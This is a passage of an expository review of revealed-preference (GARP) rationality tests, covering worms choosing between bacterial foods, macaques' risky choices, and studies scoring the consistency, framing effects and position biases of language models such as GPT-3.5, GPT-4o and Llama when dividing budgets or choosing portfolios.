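The two goods were species of bacteria. Worms grow somewhat faster on *Comamonas*, the high-quality food (H), than on *Bacillus simplex*, the medium-quality food (M). Trained worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods, while untrained worms had encountered only ordinary laboratory bacteria.

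The researchers placed a single worm in a microfluidic chip, a small block with narrow channels for liquid. A vacuum clamp held the worm by its middle where a stream of H met a stream of M. Its head was free and swung between the streams, as it does when the worm crawls. The worm swallows by contracting its throat, and electrodes in the chip recorded the electrical signal from each contraction, or pump. A video showed which stream the mouth was in at each pump. The researchers recorded 12 minutes of feeding.

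Pumps served as money. If a stream is twice as dense with bacteria, the worm needs half as many pumps to eat the same amount, so the price of a food is 1 divided by its density. Write d for density, n for the number of pumps in one food and N for the total number of pumps. Consumption relative to the total is q = nd/N, and therefore

q_H/d_H + q_M/d_M = 1.

This is a budget line. The worm's choices must fall on it, because each pump made in one stream is a pump not made in the other. The calculation assumes that each pump takes in about the same volume of liquid, which Katzen and colleagues consider likely but did not measure.

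The experimenters created seven budget lines by changing the two densities. Each worm faced only one budget line, because a longer session might have changed its appetite. The experiment used 203 worms, with 6 to 28 for each combination of budget line and training. The GARP test used each group's average choice.

The groups responded strongly to price, spending more of their pumps on H as it became relatively denser and most of their pumps on M when H was dilute enough. Training shifted choices towards H at a given price. Neither the seven averages for trained worms nor the seven for untrained worms contained a GARP violation. To check whether sampling error had hidden one, the researchers simulated 100 million data sets with the same means and standard errors, and found no violations.

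But the seven lines made an easy test, which random choices would pass 87% of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to the worms' choices on those lines and used it to predict what worms would choose on the 11 budget lines from *GARP for Kids*, a test random choices would pass only 6% of the time. The predicted choices passed at least 98% of the time, but the researchers did not test worms on these 11 lines.

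### Why the predicted worms had to pass

The shape of the fitted curve guarantees this result, so it is less impressive than it looks. The curve gives the share of pumps spent on H, which rises steadily as H becomes cheaper relative to M. Katzen and colleagues prove that no agent with such a curve can violate GARP.

Suppose two budget lines cross, and the stream of H is denser on line B than on line A. A violation requires the worm to eat more H than at the crossing point on line A, and less H than at the crossing point on line B. The worm uses a larger share of its pumps on H on line B, and each of those pumps brings in more H. It therefore eats more H on line B than on line A, so no violation is possible. With two goods, the absence of direct contradictions also rules out longer cycles. The 2% of predictions that failed did so because of the random noise that the researchers added to the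 curve.

The 11-line exercise thus adds little to the finding that worms eat relatively more of a food when it is relatively cheaper. The proof is more informative because it shows how little an agent needs to pass. Katzen and colleagues also describe a person who passed a GARP test with a curve that went up and down, so a steady curve is sufficient but not necessary for consistency.

They fitted a utility function as well, of a kind that economists often use for human consumers:

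U = [β q_H^ρ + (1 − β) q_M^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here β sets the weight on H, and ρ determines how easily one food replaces the other. At ρ = 1 the foods are perfect substitutes, and the worm would normally spend every pump on one of them. At lower values it does better with a mixture. The function fitted the averages closely, and both β and ρ were higher for trained worms. However, a function with two adjustable parameters can fairly easily fit a smooth trend through seven points, and Afriat's theorem already guarantees that some utility function fits any set of choices that contains no violations.

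### How a worm could do this

The worms pumped at almost the same rate in both foods. They ate more of one by bending further towards its side, which kept their heads in its stream for longer.

Katzen and colleagues looked for the cause in a pair of sensory neurons called AWC, which become active when food disappears. AWC also responded within a couple of seconds when the researchers switched the liquid from H to M, which is about as fast as the head swings. Earlier work had shown that activating AWC cuts a head bend short. A worm whose head swings into the worse food would therefore turn back sooner.

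AWC activity did not track the utility of the chosen mixture, the worm's preference for H or the value of either food. It was highest when the two streams were about equally dense, so that density gave the worm no help in choosing. The researchers suggest that AWC signals differences in quality and that other sensory neurons supply the rest of the information. The worm will have the steadily rising curve that GARP requires if neurons that respond to losing food shorten the bends, neurons that respond to finding it lengthen them, and both effects change steadily with relative price. The researchers have yet to test this proposal, which does not involve calculating a utility or comparing two bundles.

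Monkeys may work differently from worms. In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) found neurons in the macaque orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, that combine information about the two drinks in a bundle into a single signal. These signals fit the monkeys' indifference curves, so they are much closer to a representation of utility than anything researchers found in AWC.

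### Technical, psychological and biological rationality

The worm experiment makes it necessary to say what kind of rationality a GARP test measures. Katzen and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Technical rationality is consistency among choices, as measured by GARP.
- Psychological rationality is a matter of how the agent decides, and requires logically consistent reasoning.
- Biological rationality means choosing in a way that promotes inclusive fitness, roughly the spread of the agent's genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives.

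None of the three kinds of rationality requires either of the others. The worms' averages meet the technical standard, but Katzen and colleagues do not claim that any reasoning produced them. Biological rationality is harder to judge. Worms grow about 16% faster on H than on M (0.50 a day compared with 0.43). If only growth mattered, a worm should feed only on M whenever M is more than 16% denser than H, and only on H otherwise. The worms usually ate a mixture. Perhaps a mixed diet has nutritional benefits, or sampling both streams gives the worm information about its surroundings. Worms may also find it hard to stay in one stream because they have to swing their heads. The experiment does not show what the worms were maximizing, if anything, which limits what can be concluded about their goals.

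### Where animals are less consistent

The same species has less consistent preferences for smells. Katzen and colleagues cite experiments by Iwanir and co-authors (2019), in which worms chose between pairs of attractive odours. Their preferences were mostly transitive, with a considerable number of exceptions. Cohen and co-authors (2019) found that adding a third option usually left a worm's preference between two others unchanged, again with many exceptions.

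Katzen and colleagues argue that the odour tests cannot establish utility maximization because they do not vary the amounts on offer, and so cannot check whether the animal prefers more to less. That is true, but the tests can detect cycles among three or more options, which could occur even if the curve for each pair of foods rose steadily. It would be useful to know whether worms remain consistent with three foods, but the chip has only two streams.

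Monkeys' choices also violate expected utility theory, the stricter standard on which the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. Its independence axiom says that an agent that prefers gamble A to gamble B must still prefer the mixture containing A when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions. Suppose a monkey prefers a certain 0.25 ml of juice to a 60% chance of 0.5 ml. Mixing each option half and half with getting nothing gives a 50% chance of 0.25 ml and a 30% chance of 0.5 ml, and the monkey should still prefer the chance of the smaller amount.

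In *Risky choice*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Seak and Schultz (2022) ran many tests of this kind on three macaques, which made thousands of choices. The monkeys seldom reversed their preferences outright, but often shifted them substantially, for example by choosing one option much less often after the mixing. These shifts were about as frequent and strong as those other researchers have reported in people. In *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys*, Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) also found that people and monkeys made comparable risky choices.

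Even a monkey that maximized expected utility would shift some of its choices if it made occasional errors. Halving both probabilities also halves the difference in expected utility, which makes the choice harder and errors more likely. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues therefore compared several models of noisy choice. The best one included uneven weighting of probabilities, and it explained the monkeys' choices better than expected utility did.

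These violations do not imply cycles, because a monkey that overweights small probabilities can still rank all gambles consistently. Macaques do satisfy another part of expected utility theory, the continuity axiom. Under this axiom, if a monkey ranks three rewards from best to worst, it should be indifferent between the middle one and some gamble between the best and the worst. *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom* reports that monkeys traded off the size of a reward against its probability in the systematic way the axiom predicts.

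### What averaging hides

Each worm in the GARP test faced only one budget, so no worm could have contradicted itself. The same was true of the opera donors in Bavaria. Averaging can conceal individual inconsistency, and it can also make random choices pass the test. If every worm had divided its pumps at random, each group's average would have been close to half on H and half on M, whatever the prices. An agent that always spends half its budget on each good never violates GARP, so the averages of random worms would almost always pass, even on the 11 harder lines.

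The pass rates of 87% and 6% for random choice come from drawing one random share for each budget line, as if a single random worm faced all the lines. Applying them to a group's averages greatly overstates the chance of detecting random worms. The large changes in the averages with price are better evidence against random choice.

Averaging repeated choices by one animal has a similar effect. A monkey might choose A over B, B over C and A over C, each in 80% of trials. Its majority preferences would be transitive. But if errors are independent, its choices in a single trial of each pair would form a cycle 16% of the time, which is closer to the 25% expected from random choice than to the 0% expected from perfectly transitive choice.

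Pooling choices from different animals can also make consistent animals look inconsistent. Suppose one monkey ranks three foods A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each monkey is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. In practice, pooling probably makes animals look more consistent more often than it makes them look less consistent, because random errors are common and tend to cancel out.

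Which trials researchers count also matters. Chen and colleagues analysed a capuchin's choices only after its spending had stayed within one token for five consecutive sessions, and Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues first trained their macaques in more than 10,000 trials. Both are sensible ways to ensure that an animal understands its options. But the Berkeley participants had one session of 50 choices, and a single bad choice could lower their CCEI. They would probably have scored higher if they had practised for months and the experimenters had averaged their choices on each budget.

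Researchers could make the comparison fairer by scoring one animal's individual choices on many different budgets. This should be feasible with macaques, which can make hundreds of choices a day. It would be harder with worms, whose appetite may change after a few minutes of feeding.

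## Language models dividing a budget between two goods

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are in some ways easier to test than animals. A model never gets full, it can face thousands of budgets in a day, and researchers can score its individual choices instead of an average. Chen and colleagues ran the first such test in 2023, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, using GPT-3.5-Turbo, the OpenAI model that powered ChatGPT at the time. Much stronger models have since replaced it.

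### GPT-3.5 and 347 people

The researchers told the model to act as a human decision maker and to choose what it liked most. In each of 25 rounds, it divided 100 points between two goods at exchange rates that changed from round to round. For example, a point might yield $0.80 from asset A or $0.20 from asset B. Both rates were between 0.1 and 1, and at least one was always 0.5 or more.

The task had four versions. In the risk version, the goods were two assets with equal chances of being the only one to pay out. The other versions used money today versus money in a month, money for the decision maker versus money for a stranger, and meat versus tomatoes. Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times, which gave 10,000 choices in total. They also checked that the model understood the task, for instance by asking what 90 points in one asset and 10 in the other would pay, and it answered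 correctly every time.

In July 2023, 347 people, a representative sample of Americans recruited online, did the same tasks. Each person made 100 decisions, 25 for each version. The median participant finished in about half an hour, or 18 seconds a decision, including time spent on the instructions. Everyone received $6, and one person in 30 also got a bonus, which usually depended on one of their choices.

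| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mean CCEI, people | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | 95% | 89% | 81% | 92% |
| People with no violation | 61% | 79% | 52% | 43% |

The budgets were a demanding test, since 99.9% of the simulated random choosers violated GARP and their mean CCEI was about 0.72. GPT-3.5 also scored better than people on the Houtman–Maks index, the money pump index and the minimum cost index. People might have done better with more time and a larger stake, but their scores were already close to the top of the scale and well above the average in the Dutch survey.

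To test whether the model had scored well by always choosing from the same part of the budget line, Chen and colleagues measured how closely its quantities followed the prices. They used a rank correlation that equals −1 if an agent always buys relatively less of a good when its relative price rises. The averages ranged from −0.951 to −0.992 for GPT-3.5 and from −0.673 to −0.826 for people. But this check cannot rule out the simple rule of putting 50 points on each good in every round. An agent following that rule gets fewer units of whichever good has become more expensive, so it scores −1 without looking at the prices.

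### The same rule for money and tomatoes

The utility functions that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's choices show that it did respond to the prices. These functions belong to the same family as the one fitted to the worms, where α is the weight on the first good and ρ again reflects how readily one good replaces the other. In all four versions, α was between 0.501 and 0.512, and ρ was between 0.466 and 0.520.

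If both parameters are exactly ½, the best choice follows a simple rule. Let a and b be the exchange rates and s the number of points spent on the first good. The agent then maximizes

√(as) + √(b(100 − s)),

which is highest where a/s = b/(100 − s), or

s = 100a/(a + b).

The agent divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates. At rates of 0.8 and 0.2, it puts 80 points on the first good and 20 on the second. The four functions fitted to GPT-3.5 give 80, 78, 83 and 79 points for the first good at these rates. In a sample answer from the paper for the sharing version, the model kept 80 points and gave away 20.

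An agent can follow this rule without knowing what the goods are, and it will always satisfy GARP because the rule maximizes a utility function. The fitted functions show that GPT-3.5's answers depended heavily on the two numbers and hardly at all on whether the numbers referred to dollars next month or kilograms of tomatoes, though they do not prove that it calculated proportions.

People distinguished more between the goods than GPT-3.5 did. When a point is worth four times as much to the stranger as to the person deciding, the function fitted to people's choices predicts keeping about 70 points, while the one fitted to GPT-3.5's choices predicts keeping about 20. With money at two dates, the function fitted to people's choices predicts putting nearly everything on the date with the better rate. Putting everything on that date is another simple rule that always passes the rationality test,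 which may be why people scored highest on that version.

The model's explanations were less reliable than its choices. In one sample answer, it spent 70 points on meat and 30 on tomatoes and gave as one reason that meat was "more expensive", but each point bought four times as much meat as tomato.

### The same budgets in a different format

Chen and colleagues then changed how they presented the budgets. In one variation they inverted the prices, so that "1 point returns 0.8 dollars" became "1.25 points return 1 dollar". In another they listed 11 bundles from the budget line and asked the model to pick one.

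| Mean CCEI of GPT-3.5 | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Prices the other way round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| List of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

Averaged over the four versions, GPT-3.5's consistency score fell by about 0.15 with reversed prices and by about the same amount with the lists. A separate group of people saw each format. Their mean score fell by 0.027 with reversed prices and by 0.009 with the lists, which was not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the usual format but about 0.1 less consistent in the other two. In the sharing version with reversed prices, it scored slightly below the average random chooser.

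The lower scores show a framing effect in which the model's choices in the new format did not fit any single set of preferences. All 25 rounds in a run used the same format, so if the new wording had only changed the model's preferences, it could still have scored 1 by sticking to the new ones.

The correlation between prices and quantities also weakened. With reversed prices, it averaged −0.053 for risk, −0.116 for time and −0.499 for food. For sharing it was +0.267, so the model tended to give relatively more to the person who was more expensive to give to. With lists, the correlations were around −0.5 to −0.6.

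In one pair of sample answers, GPT-3.5 divided the same budget differently under the two wordings. When a point was worth $0.80 today or $0.20 in a month, it allocated 75 points to today. When a dollar cost 1.25 points today or 5 points in a month, it allocated 40 points to today, which gave it $32 now and $12 later. Its stated reason for the second split was "betting on the potential to earn more returns in the future". It converted points into dollars correctly in both cases, so arithmetic errors do not explain the difference.

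### Are stock answers to blame?

Chen and colleagues conjecture that GPT-3.5 fell back on phrases common in its training text. Writing about dividing things often mentions a "50-50 split", so an unfamiliar wording might push the model towards the middle of the budget line. A list might push it towards the first or last item, because writing about choosing between options often mentions "all or nothing".

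Splitting the budget evenly always gives a CCEI of 1 and a price correlation of −1. With reversed prices, GPT-3.5 had neither, so an even split alone cannot explain its low scores. It must have often divided the budget unevenly, in ways that did not fit the prices.

The model may also have sometimes misread the numbers, since a larger number means a better deal in the usual format but a worse one in the reversed format. But a model that made this mistake every time could still pass the test. Suppose it divided its 100 points in proportion to prices of 1.25 and 5. It would spend 20 points on the first good and 80 on the second, and receive 16 units of each. It would also get equal quantities at any other prices, which is consistent with wanting the two goods only in pairs. A model would get a low score only if it switched between rules or followed no rule.

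The conjecture about lists is more convincing. GPT-3.5 chose bundles from the ends of the budget line much more often when it saw a list, and such choices can lower its CCEI sharply. For example, if the model spent everything on the more expensive good in two rounds, with rates of 0.2 and 0.8 in one and the reverse in the other, those two choices alone would lower its CCEI to 0.25. But always taking the first option would be perfectly consistent, so here too the model must have switched between options.

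### What a hundred runs are evidence of

Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to 0. At this setting a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so the 100 runs are very different from 100 people, who each have their own tastes.

Chen and colleagues ran a check that shows how alike the runs were. They built 10,000 artificial participants, each with 25 choices drawn at random from different runs, and did the same with the choices of different people.

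| Share violating GARP | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual GPT-3.5 runs | 5% | 11% | 19% | 8% |
| Choices mixed from different GPT-3.5 runs | 7.9% | 26.3% | 26.0% | 8.5% |
| Choices mixed from different people | 95.4% | 96.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Combining different people's choices almost always produces a contradiction, because people want different things, but combining choices from different runs of the model makes little difference for decisions about risk and food, and only a moderate difference for those about time and sharing. In a later summary of the experiment, Chen and colleagues describe the model's patterns as highly similar across repetitions.

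The runs are therefore best treated as repeated measurements of one agent. GPT-3.5 passed 81 of 100 runs with these instructions, which gives a fairly precise estimate of its pass rate, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The runs do not show that language models in general are more consistent than people, even though the paper's significance tests compare them with a sample of individuals. Testing a second model or a second set of instructions would help answer that question more than another hundred runs would.

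Raising the temperature to 0.5 or 1 left the mean scores about the same, although some of the fitted preferences varied more between runs. The model also failed more often to give a usable answer, in 4.7% of cases at 0.5 and 9.8% at 1. Chen and colleagues excluded these cases, so the scores cover only the usable answers.

Telling GPT-3.5 to act as a particular kind of person had no detectable effect on the consistency of its choices. Chen and colleagues tried eight descriptions, including a young child, an elderly person and someone with an elementary school education. They regard the result as reassuring evidence that the model treats demographic groups alike. It also means the model was a poor stand-in for those groups, since real people's consistency does vary with age and education.

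### GPT-4 as chooser and adviser

Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a similar task with two risky assets in the first version of *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*. Its mean CCEI over 300 runs was 0.998, the same as GPT-3.5's in the risk version of the task. But the 5th, 25th and 50th percentiles were all 0.997, so at least half of the runs violated GARP, compared with 5% for GPT-3.5. The violations were too small to lower the mean much. All 300 runs used the same 25 budgets, and the repeated score of 0.997 suggests that GPT-4 kept making the same small mistake.

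GPT-4's input for each choice included its answers from all the earlier rounds. Kim and colleagues included these answers to imitate an experiment with people, who can remember what they chose. But this record may help a model more than memory helps a person, because the model has access to every previous answer exactly as given and can continue the pattern.

They also asked GPT-4 to recommend investments to a customer. Without any information about the customer, its recommendations had a mean CCEI of 1.000, to three decimal places. When it was given the 25 choices of a participant in the Dutch survey and made recommendations for that person, the mean over all 1,182 participants fell to 0.970, and the lowest 5% of scores were at or below 0.778. The consistency of its recommendations therefore depended partly on whose choices it was given. For example, one participant had favoured the asset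 with the lower return even though both were equally likely to pay out, and GPT-4 recommended doing the same.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 had learned the customers' preferences by giving it simulated choices that perfectly maximized a known utility function. When GPT-4 had seen only one choice, its recommendations were unrelated to the customer's risk aversion. With 10 or more choices, they were related to it, most strongly with 175. However many choices it saw, GPT-4 was much worse at learning disappointment aversion, the tendency to give extra weight to the lower of two possible payoffs.

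### Four models from 2024 and 2025

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that tested which details of the set-up matter. It used the risk and sharing tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o, DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The smaller models have roughly 8 and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

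In the basic set-up, each model answered one question at a time and could see the earlier conversation. It read a worked example, answered comprehension questions and learned that one round would, hypothetically, count for payment. Wang and colleagues ran every condition 100 times. In one variation, they put all 25 questions into a single prompt. In another, they replaced the free choice of points with 21 options in steps of 5 points.

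| Mean CCEI | Task | Basic set-up | One long prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| | Sharing | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| | Sharing | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| | Sharing | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| | Sharing | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

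The two large models were almost perfectly consistent in every format. The small models did well only in the basic set-up, and all eight drops in their scores were statistically significant. With one long prompt, Qwen's risk score was close to 0.72, the average for random choosers on Chen and colleagues' budgets.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives a model less support for reasoning step by step. A simpler possibility is that a small model given 25 pairs of numbers at once may match an answer to the wrong pair, so its choices have little to do with the prices. Researchers could check this by testing whether the answers fit the prices of a neighbouring round.

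Wang and colleagues conclude that multiple choice harmed GPT-3.5's performance but not GPT-4o's because the newer model is more advanced. GPT-4o did perform well with multiple choice in their test, but the test also offered 21 options instead of 11 and added a worked example and a payment rule. Any of these changes may have made the task easier. Wang and colleagues also did not repeat the reversed prices, which caused GPT-3.5's worst score, so it is unknown whether GPT-4o would have performed well with them.

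Neither varying the temperature between 0 and 1 nor removing the hypothetical payment changed any model's consistency, but Qwen became less consistent as the hypothetical stakes rose. Leaving out the worked example affected scores in the sharing task but not in the risk task.

### Do expert roles make a model less consistent?

Wang and colleagues also told the models to answer as a particular kind of person. They used 14 of these personas, covering sex, age, education, ethnicity and occupation, and listed typical duties for each occupation. They compared four models with and without each persona on two tasks, and found no significant difference in CCEI in any of the 112 comparisons.

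In a second set of experiments, mostly games about sharing or contributing money, personas did significantly change the average choice in 36% of comparisons, and occupations did so in 48%. So the models were not simply ignoring the instructions. A persona can change what an agent chooses without making it inconsistent, just as two people with different tastes can both satisfy GARP.

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports the opposite result for expert roles. Wen told o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, to act as a biotechnology expert, an economist or a basic agent with no specialty. The mean CCEI was 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist, compared with 0.916 and 0.850 for two versions of the basic agent. Wen argues that experts concentrate on the priorities of their field, such as safety, and neglect the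 overall trade-off.

The expert scores are too low to fit this explanation. Random choosers averaged about 0.72 on Chen and colleagues' budgets, so an expert who merely ignored the prices should have scored far above 0.127. Someone who cared only about safety would score 1 by always buying the safer good.

The numbers are also inconsistent. Wen counts 88 violations in 100 runs for the biotechnology expert, so at least 12 runs must have had no violation and scored 1. Those 12 runs alone contribute 0.12 to the mean score of 0.127, so the other 88 would have to average less than 0.01. But on budgets with Chen and colleagues' exchange rates, an agent that spends all its points cannot score below 0.1, because no price changes by more than a factor of ten.

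The figures for GPT-3.5, which Wen takes from the earlier study, have the same problem. Wen lists three violations in 100 runs and a mean CCEI of 0.873, but with at least 97 perfect scores, the mean could not be below 0.97. An error in recording the answers or calculating the index seems more likely than a real collapse in consistency. Even without such an error, the comparison would be hard to interpret because the basic agent had 99 violations in one version and 70 in the other.

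Wang and colleagues have a much stronger design. They changed only the persona, tested it on four models, corrected for the large number of comparisons and reported how often the models gave invalid answers. They ran 100 simulations per condition, although they calculated from the spread of GPT-3.5's scores that about 24 would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01. The small models' scores probably vary more, so the study could have missed effects somewhat larger than 0.01 in those models, but drops of 0.5 or more, like those Wen reports, would have been obvious.

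Andrews nevertheless cites Wen's finding that expert personas substantially reduce compliance with GARP. Detailed professional rules might still make a model's choices less consistent, even if a job title and a list of duties do not. To test this, researchers would need to add only such rules to Wang and colleagues' basic set-up.

### Tests still missing

No known GARP budget test covers a model released in 2026, gives a language model more than two goods, or follows an agent doing real shopping. The most recent models with known scores are o1-mini, which Wen tested, and the model versions released between July 2024 and March 2025 that Wang and colleagues tested.

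Some newer studies give language models similar tasks. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked versions of GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok to divide a social budget among twelve spending areas in Spain and Germany. It found that all four gave far less to pensions than actual European budgets do, but it did not test whether a model's choices would be inconsistent if prices changed. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies revealed-preference checks to choices among risky portfolios, which also depend on how models handle probability.

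Andrews points out that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and expects richer tests to be more demanding. Adding goods alone might not make a test harder, because an agent that divides its points in proportion to the exchange rates satisfies GARP with any number of goods. A model could pass a test with ten goods by applying the same formula to ten numbers. Real shopping would be harder because the agent would not be given exchange rates. It would have to find the prices itself and compare products that differ in size and quality.

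## Language models choosing between risky options

Some researchers give models short menus, usually of two gambles or investments, instead of a budget to divide in any proportion, and check the axioms of rational choice one at a time. Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster tested twelve models this way in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. Each menu described two portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the returns vary. One might offer 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The model had to answer with a single letter, A or B, without reasoning first. Five models were closed, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and the other seven were open-weight, so anyone can inspect their internal calculations.

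### Reading a model's scores as utilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Before each token, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, then

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ).

Suppose A has a score of 2, B has a score of 1, and all other tokens have scores low enough to ignore. At a temperature of 1, the model answers A with probability e²/(e² + e), or 73%. The probability rises to 88% at a temperature of 0.5, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0.

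Economists get the same formula from a random utility model, which Daniel McFadden applied to human choices in 1972. The chooser adds a random shock to the utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total,

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ.

If the shocks εᵢ are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, the difference between two of them is below x with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). At a temperature of 1, A is chosen unless B's shock exceeds A's by more than 1, so the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), again 73%. The scores therefore serve as utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the shocks.

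Economists have to estimate people's utilities from many choices. Buchanan and Foster could read utilities directly from the open-weight models, but for the closed models they mostly relied on asking the same question 20 to 50 times.

The formula fits any set of scores, even those of an untrained model, so its fit does not show that a model has stable preferences. Scores within one menu are just numbers and cannot form a cycle, so contradictions can only appear between menus.

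### Six measures of consistency

Many models favour options in a particular list position. To separate this bias from the model's preference between the portfolios, Buchanan and Foster showed each menu twice, with the portfolios swapped. Suppose A's score is 3 higher than B's when portfolio X is listed as A, and 1 lower than B's when X is listed as B. The model's preference for X is half the difference between 3 and −1, which is 2. The advantage of being listed as A is half their sum, which is 1.

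The six measures are:

- Completeness is the probability that the answer is one of the letters on the menu.
- Reflexivity compares the probabilities of A and B when both describe the same portfolio. Equal probabilities score 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.6, and always picking the same letter scores 0.
- Monotonicity is the share of menus on which the model favours a portfolio that has both a higher return and a lower risk.
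- Transitivity uses three portfolios, shown in pairs. If the model prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it should prefer X to Z. A random chooser would agree with such a chain half the time.
- Continuity takes a portfolio that the model likes less than a reference portfolio and changes it in steps into one that it likes more. The preference should switch somewhere along the way.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) adds a third portfolio that is worse than both others. The odds between the original two should stay the same. If they change by a factor of k, the score is 2/(1 + k), so a threefold change scores 0.5.

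All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The continuity test is lenient, since a model that switched back and forth several times would also pass. Completeness was at least 0.90 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 0.758. The other three measures varied more.

| Model | Transitivity | Reflexivity | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
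| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

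Cycles were rare except in Claude 4.5 Haiku, which violated transitivity in one chain in seven. Sampling error may explain some of these violations, because 25 answers may be too few to show which of two similar portfolios a model prefers. But Sonnet and the OpenAI models were tested in the same way and produced no cycles. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) also found that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity. The only violations were in versions trained to chat or follow instructions.

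### Position and the third option

Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, so they nearly always chose the same letter when the portfolios were identical. Buchanan and Foster argue that this has no economic consequence, because the model ends up with the same portfolio either way. But their appendix shows that position also affects choices between different portfolios. After the portfolios swapped places, the open-weight models picked the same letter as before on 14% of menus where a higher return came with higher risk, and on 42% of menus where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. They never did so when one portfolio was better on both return and risk.

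The transitivity scores don't show this problem because Buchanan and Foster calculated them after removing the position effect. If portfolios X, Y and Z are about equally good and a model always picks the one listed first, someone who lists X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X will get a cycle. Averaging over both orders removes the cycle, but a person who asks each question only once can still get one.

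Adding an inferior third portfolio changed every model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 for independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is what a model would get if those odds changed by a factor of about 15 on every menu. Even a change that large may not alter the model's usual choice, since a model whose odds in favour of a portfolio fell from 100:1 to about 6.5:1 would still choose it most of the time.

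A low score can also mean that a model has strong preferences. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. They also estimated how far a model's scores move when V rises by 1. The figure was 1.48 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was close to indifferent between many portfolios. Dividing the average position effect on these menus by this figure expresses it in units of expected return. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of return. For Gemma 4, being listed second was worth about 0.4 points. Among the open-weight models, the one with the best reflexivity score thus had the largest position effect relative to its preferences, and the one with the worst score had the smallest.

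A training experiment supports this reading of the IIA scores. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same risk aversion but different strengths of preference. As the strength rose from 1 to 2 to 4, the IIA score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 to 0.50.

### Risk aversion that depends on the wording

Every model was risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. This range is wide enough to change which of two portfolios a model prefers. For example, the fitted functions predict that Ministral would prefer a portfolio with an 8% return and a standard deviation of 15%, while Qwen 3 8B would prefer a riskier one with a 14% return and a standard deviation of 35%.

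When Buchanan and Foster presented the same figures in a more compact format, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, low enough for it to prefer the riskier portfolio too. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, making it almost risk-neutral. High transitivity scores do not rule out this kind of framing effect.

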